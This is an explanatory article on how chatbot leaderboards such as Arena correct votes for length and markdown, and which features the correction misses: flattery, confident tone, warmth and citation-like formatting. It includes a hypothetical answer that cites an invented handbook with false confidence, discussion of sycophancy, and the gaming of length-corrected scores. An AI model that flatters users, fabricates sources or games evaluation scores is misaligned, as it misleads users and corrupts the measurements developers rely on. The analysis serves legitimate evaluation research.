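# Stylistic biases that length and markdown controls leave uncorrected

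## How style control works and which features it does not measure

Style control is a statistical correction to rankings of large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Many of these rankings are based on pairwise votes, in which a person or another language model reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Voters tend to favour longer answers and answers with headings, bold type and lists. Style control estimates how strong this tendency is and removes its effect from each model's score. It corrects only for the features it measures, and the usual versions do not measure others that may also win votes, such as an assured tone, a compliment to the user or a reference at the end of a paragraph.

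### Where the votes come from and where they go

The best-known public source of pairwise votes is Arena, a website also called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer side by side, and the visitor picks a winner or declares a tie. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear only after the vote, and a vote counts towards the ranking only if the voter did not know which models were answering. Other companies run arenas that work the same way.

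Collecting human votes takes time and money, so developers also use two automatic substitutes. An AI judge is a language model instructed to choose between answers or grade them. A reward model scores single answers, and developers train it on many pairwise votes so that it gives higher scores to the kind of answer voters preferred. They then use the scores to select among candidate answers or to train another model to produce high-scoring ones. In October 2024 Arena said that most language models were optimised against a judge or reward model of this sort. Since July 2026 the site has also offered a service that ranks models using reward models built on millions of its users' preferences, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026). A bias in how people vote on a leaderboard can therefore also affect how models are trained and ranked elsewhere.

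### From votes to scores

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed for experiments on paired comparisons. Each language model $m$ gets one number, its strength $\beta_m$, and the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

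The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%.

To estimate the strengths, number the votes from 1 to $n$ and the models from 1 to $M$. For vote $i$, let $X_i$ be a list of $M$ numbers, with $+1$ in the place of the model on the left of the screen, $-1$ in the place of the model on the right, and 0 everywhere else. The product $X_i^\top \beta$ is then simply the left model's strength minus the right model's. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if the left answer won and 0 if it lost. The estimated strengths $\hat{\beta}$ are the ones that predict the votes with the least average error. With $p_i = \sigma(X_i^\top \beta)$ as the predicted probability that the left answer wins vote $i$, they are the values of $\beta$ that minimise

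$$\frac{\ell(p_1, Y_1) + \ell(p_2, Y_2) + \dots + \ell(p_n, Y_n)}{n}$$

The error $\ell$ is the binary cross-entropy, which equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to the actual outcome. A wrong prediction made with 99% confidence therefore produces a much larger error than one made with 55%. The formula uses only the differences between strengths, so adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change its predictions, and the scale needs a fixed reference point. In the analysis published with a release of 140,000 conversations, Arena (2025) set one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points.

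A model's estimated strength in this regression measures how well it wins votes. A correct proof raises it, and so do bullet points if voters like them.

### The correction of August 2024

LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, a post by the research group that then ran Chatbot Arena, introduced style control in August 2024. It responded to users' complaints that GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, ranked surprisingly high, and that the Claude models ranked lower than many people's experience with them suggested. In the post's hypothetical example, a single score per model cannot distinguish an accurate but terse model from one that makes more errors but writes long, flowery answers in attractive markdown (the simple markup that produces headings, bold type and lists).

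The remedy adds a second term inside the logistic function, so that the predicted probability of a win for the left answer in vote $i$ becomes

$$p_i = \sigma(X_i^\top \beta + Z_i^\top \gamma)$$

The regression then estimates $\beta$ and $\gamma$ together, again by minimizing the average error $\ell(p_i, Y_i)$ over all votes. $Z_i$ lists $S$ measured style differences, called covariates, between the left and right answers in vote $i$, and $\gamma$ holds one coefficient for each. These coefficients are the same for every model and every vote, so the whole leaderboard shares one estimate of the effect of extra length. If long answers win more often than the strengths of their models would predict, the coefficient on length rises and the estimated strengths of models that write long answers fall. The leaderboard then ranks models by $\hat{\beta}$ alone, which estimates how they would compare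 if their answers matched on every property in $Z$.

LMSYS chose four covariates: the length of the answer in tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), the number of markdown headers, the number of bold elements and the number of lists. For each one, with $f_A$ and $f_B$ as the counts in the two answers, the regression uses

$$z = \text{normalize}\left(\frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}\right)$$

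Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. A difference of 20 tokens gives a fraction of about 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. The outer normalisation puts the four covariates on a common scale so that their coefficients are comparable.

In the regression with all four covariates, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. If "normalize" means division by the standard deviation, as it usually does, then an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival would win about 56% of the time between otherwise equal models. When LMSYS ran the regression with only the markdown counts, the coefficient on lists was 0.111, more than three times as large as when length was included. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so part of the apparent preference for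 lists was due to length.

Model ranks changed as follows when LMSYS controlled for all four covariates, first over all prompts and then over a subset of hard prompts. Models can share a rank.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
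| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

Both complaints had something to them, then. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini owed a good part of their standing to presentation, and the Claude models had been paying for their plainness. (The post also says that Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially, which is hard to square with its own figures.)

LMSYS was careful not to overstate what the correction shows, because the data are observational and answer lengths were not assigned at random. Step-by-step reasoning makes a model's answer longer and may also make it right more often, so the regression can attribute some of the benefit of reasoning to length. LMSYS said that it wanted to run randomised trials to settle such questions.

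### Two similar corrections

The idea came from AlpacaEval, a test of 805 instructions in which a judge built on GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answer with that of a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Its designers did not correct for length at first, because people also preferred long answers, but the leaderboard proved easy to game. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) fitted a logistic regression with terms for the model's identity, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recomputed every win rate, as if both answers had been equally long. Before the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged from 22.9% when it was told to be concise to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The rank correlation with Chatbot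 Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This is good evidence that the judge had given length more weight than human voters do. It is weaker evidence that the corrected ranking is free of stylistic bias, because the Arena scores of early 2024 were not themselves corrected for style, and Dubois and colleagues say that Arena voters may well attend to surface features.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an arena inside an ordinary chat application, where users occasionally compare the model they are talking to with another, hidden model. In the raw votes, answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the other won 20% of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67%. Scale's regression controls for differences in token count, number of markdown elements and loading time, and includes a term for whichever model was already part of the conversation. With the three style controls in place,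 Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. Surprisingly, users preferred slower answers. Scale AI suspects that people take a longer wait as a sign of careful thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured confounder may be responsible. The report also lists tone, along with length and formatting, as something that can sway a user's choice, but the regression has no covariate for tone.

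### What Arena corrects for now

Style control began as an optional view. A copy of the leaderboard from early 2025 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, shows the style-controlled rank in a second column beside the main one. Later that year, style control became the default. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 Arena switched its ranking of search-equipped models back to the plain Bradley-Terry regression by default, on the grounds that style works differently in search. This exception implies that other boards had style control on. The rules of Accrue's betting market for December 2025, *Which company has top AI model end of December?*, also describe the default text ranking as having "style control on", and the changelog has no later entry reversing this.

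Public records give no sign that Arena has added tone to its style control. In April 2025, Arena published a trial analysis that included emoji counts and a tone rating among the covariates, and said that this "sentiment control" would soon reach every category of the leaderboard. The data it released in July 2025 include token and markdown counts for style control but nothing on tone. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) states that the changelog lists every change of method from that month on, and no entry up to late October 2026 adds a tone covariate. When Arena released the full history of its leaderboards, it supplied the text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, but no version with a control for tone.

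Arena has extended the regression for other reasons. In May 2026 it began to count votes from ordinary one-model chats that the site converts into a comparison partway through. These votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier turns, so Arena added a covariate for each bias. Arena does therefore add new terms when somebody notices a bias and has a convenient way to measure it.

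In July 2026 Arena launched a separate factuality ranking to address the worry that a polished answer may hide mistakes. Arena takes a random sample of votes, breaks the two answers in each comparison into individual claims, and has search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average wins a "factuality battle", and the combined score weights these results at 25% and human votes at 75%. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's factuality and its popularity with voters, which suggests that the votes carry little information about this kind of accuracy. Arena's help page, *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), lists tone, along with formatting and length, among the things that might lead people to pick an answer full of errors. But users have to switch on the factuality ranking, and it does not correct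 for tone when both answers are equally accurate or when neither contains a checkable claim, which happens in roughly a quarter of text comparisons.

### Six features outside the regression

The features below can all vary while the four original covariates stay the same. In the examples, a user asks why an old radio has stopped working.

| Feature | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confident tone | Wording that asserts a claim without signs of doubt, whether or not the claim is correct | "The capacitor has failed. Replace it." |
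| Hedging | Wording that signals doubt | "It might be the capacitor, but I am not sure." |
| Flattery | Praise of the user or of the user's question | "Great question, you clearly have an ear for this." |
| Persona warmth | A friendly, caring or enthusiastic manner that a model keeps up across its answers | "Oh no, your poor radio! Let's get it singing again together." |
| Refusal phrasing | The way an answer declines a request, from a flat refusal to partial help with reasons | "I can't guide you through the high-voltage parts, but here is how to check the fuse." |
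| Citation-like formatting | Links, reference numbers or source names that make an answer look sourced, whether or not the sources support it | "According to the Radio Repair Handbook, capacitors cause most such faults." |

Flattery is one form of sycophancy, the wider habit of agreeing with or validating the user's view regardless of its merit. An answer can be sycophantic without praising the user, for instance by accepting their mistaken diagnosis of the radio.

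The existing controls capture each of the six features to some extent. Hedges and compliments add tokens, and a flat refusal is usually short, so the length covariate reflects a little of each. But it measures only length, so it treats twenty tokens of flattery the same as twenty tokens of useful detail. Links are markdown elements, but LMSYS counted only headers, bold and lists. Scale's broader count of markdown elements presumably includes links, but it doesn't separate them from other elements or measure whether they lead anywhere relevant.

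Style control could cover other features, because $Z_i$ can hold any number computed from the two answers. The LMSYS post mentions words typical of refusals and style features extracted automatically by a language model as possible additions. How assured an answer sounds is harder to measure than the number of bold elements, which a line of code can count, because it requires a judgement that may be wrong.

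### Two answers that the covariates cannot tell apart

Suppose a user asks at what temperature water boils on the summit of Mount Everest. The true figure is roughly 70 °C. Model A, on the left, replies that water boils there at exactly 85 °C and names an "Alpine Physics Handbook" as its source. The handbook does not exist. Model B replies that the figure is probably somewhere around 70 °C, though it is not certain of the exact value. The answers have the same layout and the same length:

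| Covariate | Answer A | Answer B | $(f_A - f_B)/(f_A + f_B)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Headers | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Bold elements | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Lists | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The user does not know the answer, finds A more convincing and votes for it. With every entry of $Z_i$ at zero, the style term $Z_i^\top \gamma$ is zero whatever the coefficients are, and the predicted probability of a win for A is $\sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$, exactly as in the regression without style control. (If the normalisation also subtracts the average difference over all votes, it adds the same constant to every vote, and that constant says nothing about these two answers.)

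Under the error function, a single vote with predicted probability $p$ and outcome $Y$ pulls each coefficient by $(Y - p)$ times the value that the coefficient multiplies. If the two models had equal strengths before the vote, then $p = 0.5$, and $Y = 1$ because A won. The pull on $\beta_A$ is $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ upwards, and the pull on $\beta_B$ is 0.5 downwards. The pull on each of the four style coefficients is $0.5 \times 0 = 0$, so the regression credits the whole vote to the models.

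If A's answer ran to 120 tokens with everything else unchanged, the length fraction would be $60/180$, or one third, and the same vote would also pull the length coefficient up by about 0.17 (before rescaling). If other long answers kept winning too, that coefficient would grow and absorb part of the advantage that would otherwise go to A's strength. The assured tone and the invented handbook have no coefficient to absorb their advantage. With the factuality ranking switched on, an audit might catch the false figure if this vote fell into the sample, but A would still keep full credit for the human vote. One vote out of many thousands hardly matters, but the effect matters when model A routinely writes like this, because the votes it wins through its manner all push $\beta_A$ in the same direction.

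## What happens to a model's score when a feature is left out

From thousands of votes like the one for the invented handbook, we can calculate how much of an unmeasured feature's appeal ends up in the models' scores, how much the length and markdown covariates absorb, and how large that appeal must be before two models swap ranks.

### Where the missing term goes

Take flattery. For vote $i$, let $u_i$ be the amount of flattery in the left answer minus the amount in the right one, on a scale where one unit is the standard deviation of this difference across all votes. Suppose that voters like flattery, and that each unit adds $d$ to the log-odds of a win (the quantity inside the logistic function, equal to the logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing). The votes then follow

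$$p_i = \sigma(X_i^\top \beta + Z_i^\top \gamma + d\,u_i)$$

but the leaderboard fits the regression without the last term. To find out where that term goes, split $u_i$ with an ordinary linear regression on the models' identities and the measured covariates:

$$u_i = X_i^\top a + Z_i^\top b + r_i$$

Here $a_m$ is model $m$'s habit, its usual level of flattery beyond what the length and markdown of its answers would predict. The slopes $b$ give the extra flattery that tends to come with longer or more heavily formatted answers. The remainder $r_i$ is peculiar to these two answers, such as a compliment that one model paid only because the user had mentioned a hobby. Substituting the split into the first equation gives

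$$p_i = \sigma\big(X_i^\top(\beta + d\,a) + Z_i^\top(\gamma + d\,b) + d\,r_i\big)$$

The first two terms have the form that the leaderboard fits, so the regression returns roughly $\beta + d\,a$ as the models' strengths and $\gamma + d\,b$ as the style coefficients. Each model's score therefore includes the effect of its habit, and the coefficients for length and markdown include the effect of the flattery they predict.

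In a linear regression, the remainder would only add noise. In a logistic regression, it also pulls every coefficient slightly towards zero, because the logistic function is nonlinear. Suppose a model wins 90% of its votes when $d\,r_i$ is zero. It would win 92.4% when $d\,r_i$ is 0.3 and 87.0% when it is −0.3. The average of these two rates is 89.7%, so the model looks slightly weaker than it is.

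Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, derived the size of this pull for clinical trials with a yes-or-no outcome. A trial with two treatment groups has the same structure as an arena with two models, where the "treatment" records which of them is on the left. In the notation used here, their result is

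$$\beta^* \approx \frac{\beta + d\,a}{\sqrt{1 + 0.346\,d^2 v}}, \qquad \gamma^* \approx \frac{\gamma + d\,b}{\sqrt{1 + 0.346\,d^2 v}}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the remainder and the stars mark the values that the estimates approach as votes accumulate. The derivation assumes normally distributed covariates, though Matthews and Badi's simulations suggest that it is usable for other distributions. In one simulation with two million cases, a true treatment coefficient of 0.5 came out at 0.482, and the formula gave 0.485. For an arena with many models the formula is an approximation that should hold well if the remainder varies about as much for one pair of models as for another.

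With $d = 0.3$ the shrinkage is at most 1.5%, since $v$ cannot exceed 1. It divides all the strengths by the same number, so it can't change their order. With stronger features, it can make the style coefficients harder to interpret. *Semiparametric Dynamic Logit Model with Endogenous Networks* (2026) gives the example of a taste for risk that raises both drinking and smoking. Omitting that taste would normally inflate the estimated link between the two, but the shrinkage can leave the estimate below the true value.

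The models' habits matter most for the ranking, and the direction of the error is easy to work out. If voters like flattery, a model that flatters more than its rivals gets a score that is too high, and one that flatters less gets a score that is too low. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) notes that researchers who reason this way about a missing variable in a linear regression often call it "signing the bias". Only differences between models affect the ranking. If every model flattered equally, $d\,a$ would add the same constant to every strength and no ranking would change, however much voters liked flattery.

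### The same thing in rating points

Leaderboards usually convert log-odds into points. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026), an analysis of the French government's arena Compar:IA, uses the standard conversion. It multiplies each strength by $400/\ln(10)$, so one unit of log-odds is about 174 points, and a gap of 400 points means tenfold odds of winning.

Suppose that $d = 0.3$, so that between equal models an answer one standard deviation more flattering than its rival wins about 57% of the time. This value is invented, but it is close to the 0.249 that LMSYS estimated for length. Suppose also that model A's answers are typically one standard deviation more flattering than model B's, and that A would score 30 points below B if their answers were equally flattering.

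| | Log-odds | Points | A's win rate against B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap with equal flattery | −0.173 | −30 | 45.7% |
| Contribution of A's habit | +0.300 | +52 | |
| Gap on the leaderboard | +0.127 | +22 | 53.2% |

The worse model leads by 22 points, and shrinkage reduces that lead by at most a third of a point. But a habitual difference of one standard deviation is large. If the differences are roughly normal, A gives the more flattering answer in at least about five out of six votes.

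This example does not involve length. Now suppose that compliments tend to make answers longer, and that among answers by the same model, each standard deviation of extra length comes with 0.2 standard deviations of extra flattery. If the true coefficient on length is 0.25, the regression estimates it as $0.25 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.31$. Let A's answers be one standard deviation longer than B's and, as before, one standard deviation more flattering in total. The extra length predicts 0.2 standard deviations of that flattery and leaves 0.8 as A's habit, so A's undeserved gain drops from 52 points to 42.

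Style control therefore corrects for some of the flattery by accident, but it also unfairly lowers other models' scores. Suppose a third model, C, writes as much as A and flatters no more than B. Its flattery is 0.2 below what its length predicts, so the length correction deducts too much, and C loses about 10 points compared with B.

### How strong must the feature be?

A reader of a leaderboard knows neither $d$ nor the habits, but can ask what values would undo a published result. If A leads B by $G$ points, an unmeasured feature accounts for more than the whole lead when

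$$d\,(a_A - a_B) > \frac{G \ln(10)}{400} \approx \frac{G}{174}$$

(Strictly, the right-hand side should be multiplied by the shrinkage factor, which is close to 1.) A strong preference for a feature on which the models barely differ can have the same effect as a weak preference for one on which they differ greatly. The last two columns below give the break-even effect of one standard deviation of the feature on the odds of winning, for two sizes of habitual difference.

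| Published lead | Break-even value of $d\,(a_A - a_B)$ | Effect on odds if habits differ by 1 SD | Effect on odds if habits differ by 0.5 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.058 | +6% | +12% |
| 30 points | 0.173 | +19% | +41% |
| 50 points | 0.288 | +33% | +78% |
| 100 points | 0.576 | +78% | +216% |

On Scale AI's leaderboard of September 2025, GPT-5 Chat led Claude Opus 4.1 by 19 points with all three style controls applied. Under the standard conversion from points to odds, an omitted feature that raised the odds of winning by 12% per standard deviation would account for that lead if the two models differed by one standard deviation in their use of it. The leaderboard doesn't show whether they differ that much in any such feature. A lead of 100 points is much safer, because few single features are likely to have so large an effect.

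Statisticians call this reasoning sensitivity analysis and have used it since at least 1959, when Jerome Cornfield and colleagues applied it to the debate about smoking and lung cancer. *The sensitivity of linear regression coefficients' confidence limits* (2009) defines it as measuring how much bias from an omitted variable it would take to nullify or reverse a study's key conclusions. The analyst doesn't have to claim that no variable is missing, and a critic who proposes one has to say how strong it would be.

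*Making sense of sensitivity* (Cinelli and Hazlett, 2020) summarises the bias from omitting a variable in linear regression as the variable's "impact times its imbalance". On an arena, the impact is $d$ and the imbalance is the difference in habits. The paper's example is a survey from Darfur, in which people injured in attacks on their villages scored about 0.1 higher on a 0-to-1 index of attitudes favourable to peace. A sceptic might object that the attacks injured more people in village centres, where attitudes may have differed anyway. Cinelli and Hazlett calculate that if the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to live in the centre, living there would have to shift attitudes by about 0.4 to explain the whole finding. One could argue that such a large shift is implausible in small, fairly uniform villages.

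They also propose a single summary number, the robustness value. It is the share of the remaining variation that an omitted variable would have to explain, both in the treatment and in the outcome, to bring the estimate to zero:

$$RV = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{f^4 + 4f^2} - f^2\right)$$

where $f$ is the coefficient's t-value (the estimate divided by its standard error) divided by the square root of the degrees of freedom. *Long Story Short* (2021) extends robustness values beyond linear regression. For a rough illustration, treat the votes between two models as a linear regression of who won on who was on the left. A lead of 22 points then has a robustness value of about 6%, and a lead of 100 points one of about 25%.

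Collecting more votes doesn't make a score more robust to an omitted feature. Cinelli and Hazlett point out that this robustness depends on how much of the outcome the treatment explains, whatever the sample size. The t-value grows with the square root of the number of votes, but their measure of robustness divides it by the square root of the degrees of freedom, which cancels that growth. An arena with millions of votes can therefore publish a very narrow confidence interval around a score that includes 52 points due to flattery.

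Deciding which values of $d$ are plausible is the hard part. A natural approach is to compare the missing feature with a measured covariate, for example by asking whether flattery could matter half as much as length. Cinelli and Hazlett show that such informal comparisons can mislead, because leaving out a variable also distorts the coefficients used for comparison. The length coefficient of 0.31 in the example above, for instance, already included some of the effect of flattery. Cinelli and Hazlett derive formal bounds to use instead. Among 64 papers from 2017 in three leading political science journals that clearly described a non-experimental strategy for identifying causes, they found only four with a formal sensitivity analysis.

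### When a model never varies its manner

The obvious remedy is to measure flattery and add it to the regression, but this works only if each model's flattery varies from answer to answer. Suppose that every answer by model $m$ contains exactly $k_m$ units of flattery. The difference between the two answers in vote $i$ is then always $X_i^\top k$, and the log-odds are

$$X_i^\top \beta + d\,X_i^\top k = X_i^\top (\beta + d\,k)$$

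Only the sum $\beta + d\,k$ affects the votes. If $d$ rises by any amount and each $\beta_m$ falls by that amount times $k_m$, every prediction stays the same. In the example with A and B, A could be 30 points worse and gain 52 from its compliments. It could also be 22 points better, with voters indifferent to compliments, or 74 points better and lose 52 because voters dislike them. All three possibilities predict a win rate of 53.2% for A, so no number of votes can distinguish them.

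This is a known property of the Bradley-Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) distinguishes static covariates, such as a tennis player's height, which stay the same for a competitor in every comparison, from dynamic ones, such as home advantage, which change with the comparison. Competitors' strengths can absorb any static covariate unless the analyst adds a further constraint. *Inference in a generalized Bradley-Terry model for paired comparisons with covariates* (2025) gives the formal condition that, once one competitor's strength is set to zero, no column in the combined table of competitors and covariates may be a weighted sum of the others. A column for flattery violates this condition if each model flatters by the same amount in every comparison.

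An analyst could give the regression a unique solution by assuming that strength and flattery are uncorrelated across models, but the estimates would then depend on that assumption. If stronger models really are warmer, for instance because careful developers attend to both accuracy and manners, the regression would count some of their strength as warmth.

No real model is perfectly constant, but the more constant a model is, the more the estimate of $d$ depends on its few untypical answers and the less precise it becomes. Persona warmth is the most vulnerable of the six features to this problem because it is by definition a lasting manner. Habit can matter a lot even for bold text. In Zilinskas and colleagues' data, the apparent effect of bold falls by more than half once the regression accounts for which model wrote each answer, and it is impossible to tell from the votes whether the difference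 reflects a liking for bold or the strength of models that use a lot of it.

Dubois and colleagues found an adversarial case of this problem in AlpacaEval, where the regression estimates a separate length effect for each model. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. Nearly all the bad answers were now short, so the regression attributed the losses to length, and setting the length difference to zero removed that effect from the score. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-corrected rate of 25.9%. They then added a mild penalty on large length effects, so that the regression would attribute poor results to the model first and to length only afterwards, which lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%. Penalising the style coefficient reduces this kind of gaming but doesn't eliminate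 it, and when a model's style is constant, the penalty also shifts the style's effect into the model's estimated strength.

The solution is to create variation deliberately, by having the same model answer in different styles or by rewriting its answers without changing their content.

### Is style a bias or part of quality?

The analysis so far assumes that flattery contaminates the score and that we want to know a model's strength without it. People can disagree about whether the same is true of length, layout or a friendly tone. The algebra can't settle this, because it applies to any unmeasured property, including good ones.

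Let $u$ be thoroughness, again with an effect of 0.3, and suppose that each standard deviation of extra length comes with half a standard deviation of extra thoroughness. The coefficient on length is then too high by $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. If a model's answers are one standard deviation longer than its rival's and, as length predicts, half a standard deviation more thorough, style control takes away 26 points that the model earned with useful content. A covariate for tone would carry the same risk. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang, Li and colleagues, 2025), the report on Arena's trial of a tone rating, acknowledges that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

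Part of the disagreement arises because a third variable can be a confounder or a mediator. A confounder influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If smokers drink more coffee, smoking is a confounder in a study of coffee and heart disease, and ignoring it will make coffee look responsible for harm done by cigarettes. A mediator lies on the path from cause to outcome. If a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, blood pressure is a mediator, and adjusting for it would hide most of the drug's effect.

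On an arena, the cause is the model and the outcome is the vote. The site usually picks the pair of models at random, and each model then produces the style, so style looks like a mediator. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang nevertheless call length and markdown confounders in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (the copy of the LMSYS post on Arena's own site), though they concede that what counts as a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation. Dubois and colleagues more precisely call length an undesirable mediator, and they aim to estimate a controlled direct effect, which here is the effect of switching models while keeping length equal. Their argument depends on the value judgement that length is an undesirable mediator.

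Ignoring a confounder biases the score, while adjusting for a mediator changes what the score measures. The unadjusted score measures how often people prefer a model's answers as written, which is how someone choosing an everyday assistant will see them. The adjusted score estimates how often people would prefer them if both models wrote in the same style. That is more useful to a developer who will reformat the output, or to anyone who uses the ranking to measure knowledge and reasoning.

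People who regard style as a bias can cite cases where it wins even though the substance is no better or is worse. Just telling AlpacaEval's baseline model to be concise or detailed moved its win rate by about 40 percentage points. Wu and Aji (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical mistakes, which is hard to defend as a judgement of quality. Dubois and colleagues argue that a feature such as length may be a fair sign of quality at first but becomes less reliable once developers start to optimise for it. Correcting for it may then be worthwhile even if this removes some real quality from the score today, because developers gain less by padding answers.

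Good presentation helps readers. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 103 studies with 12,201 participants, which found that headings, emphasis and similar signals helped people remember and apply what they learned from teaching materials. They point out, however, that learning from a text is not the same as choosing between two answers. A correction can also go wrong. For example, when Scale AI controlled for loading time alone, the version of Claude Opus 4.1 that reasons before it answers fell from second place to seventh. Yet in Scale's direct comparisons, Claude models with such reasoning beat the versions without it on difficult prompts. Part of what the control removed was probably the benefit of thinking for longer.

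If style were mostly a bias, adjusting for it should make the rankings agree better with tests of ability that don't depend on votes. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this for formatting and found that agreement was slightly lower on all seven capability benchmarks they could use. None of the differences was statistically clear, and each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models. This is weak evidence against the correction, but it undercuts the assumption that a style-controlled ranking must be closer to true ability.

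The effect of leaving a feature out probably depends on the feature. Praising a question about a broken radio seems unlikely to make the answer better. A link is valuable if the page behind it supports the claim and harmful if it doesn't. Hedging is harder to judge, since "I am not sure" is useful when the model is likely to be wrong and a nuisance when it is almost certainly right. A covariate that counts hedges would treat both cases alike, so adjusting for it would remove the credit for warranted doubt along with the penalty for needless hedging. To separate the two, the regression would need data on which answers are correct.

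Wu and Aji propose scoring answers separately on several dimensions, including factual accuracy, instead of giving one overall score. This clearly improved evaluations by AI judges, especially on accuracy, but made no significant difference for crowd workers, so separate scales may not be enough to make people notice errors. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend that arenas publish raw and adjusted rankings side by side and run experiments that vary the presentation of otherwise identical content. Such experiments can measure $d$ for formatting, and similar rewrites can measure it for flattery or confidence. Even an exact value of $d$ would not settle whether votes gained through a feature should count.

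## Arena votes re-analysed with tone, vocabulary and citations added

Researchers can estimate how much tone, vocabulary or citations sway voters by measuring the feature in answers that people have already voted on and adding it to the regression. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026, and another compared winning and losing answers without a regression. Like LMSYS's original regression, these studies are observational, so other differences between the answers may explain part of the results.

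### Tone in Arena's votes

Arena tested sentiment control in April 2025 because newer models seemed to sound more emotional than older ones. Chen and colleagues used another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to label the chatbot's tone in each conversation as very negative, negative, neutral, positive or very positive. They told it to ignore the user's messages and the mood of the subject, so a calm account of a war should count as neutral. They added these labels and an emoji count to the four covariates from August 2024, and for comparison fitted a second regression with only tone and emoji count.

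| Covariate | All covariates | Tone and emoji only |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | |
| Headers | 0.0290 | |
| Lists | 0.0201 | |
| Bold | 0.0135 | |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | −0.0048 |
| Very positive | 0.0285 | 0.0419 |
| Positive | 0.0146 | 0.0262 |
| Neutral | −0.0258 | −0.0463 |
| Negative | −0.0428 | −0.0516 |
| Very negative | −0.0034 | 0.0008 |

Voters favoured the warmer tones, but length mattered far more, and emoji made almost no difference. If Chen and colleagues scaled the covariates as LMSYS had done, one standard deviation of the "very positive" label corresponds to about 5 rating points, and one of length to about 41. The figure for tone is rough because each answer has exactly one label, so tones can only be compared with one another, and because a standardised coefficient understates the effect of a rare tone in the few answers that have it.

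Adding length and markdown to the regression moves four of the five tone coefficients 17% to 44% closer to zero. Ordinary style control therefore already removes some of the advantage of a cheerful tone, as it did with flattery in the earlier example.

In the win rates by tone, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time, and positive answers beat neutral ones 59% of the time. But very negative answers also beat neutral ones 54% of the time and negative ones 65% of the time. Chen and colleagues suspect that these votes come from prompts such as "Roast me", where a very negative answer does what the user asked.

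A win rate of 64% corresponds to a gap of 98 rating points, many times what the coefficients suggest. This is at least partly because the win rates are not adjusted for length or for which model wrote the answer. Stronger models may well also be more cheerful, since the analysis started from the observation that newer models were more expressive. If so, their wins raise the win rate of cheerful answers.

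With all ten covariates included, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and Claude 3.7 rose. These changes also include the effects of length and markdown, so they don't show how much tone alone affected a model's rank. The post gives no sample size or confidence intervals and doesn't report checking the AI labels against human judgement.

The labels are also too coarse to isolate any of the six features defined earlier. The flattering reply and the warm reply about the broken radio would both count as positive, so the coefficient combines the effects of flattery, warmth and simple enthusiasm for the subject. The confident and the hedged diagnosis would probably both count as neutral, and if so, the regression can't measure the effect of confidence or hedging. The negative label covers answers that are "slightly dismissive" or "mildly critical", so it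 groups a curt refusal with honest criticism of a user's essay.

### Human-like wording in winning and losing answers

If voters simply liked warmth, they should also prefer answers that sound like a friendly person. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, found the opposite. Their score, HumT, uses GPT-2, an early language model, to estimate whether a text $s$ is more likely to follow "He said" or "She said" than "It said":

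$$\text{HumT}(s) = \log \frac{P(\text{He said } s) + P(\text{She said } s)}{P(\text{It said } s)}$$

"Hello!" has a HumT score above zero, and a block of code has a score below zero. HumT is calculated from only the first 300 characters of an answer. To check HumT and four related scores, four annotators labelled 600 texts each. The texts they judged human-like had higher HumT scores on average.

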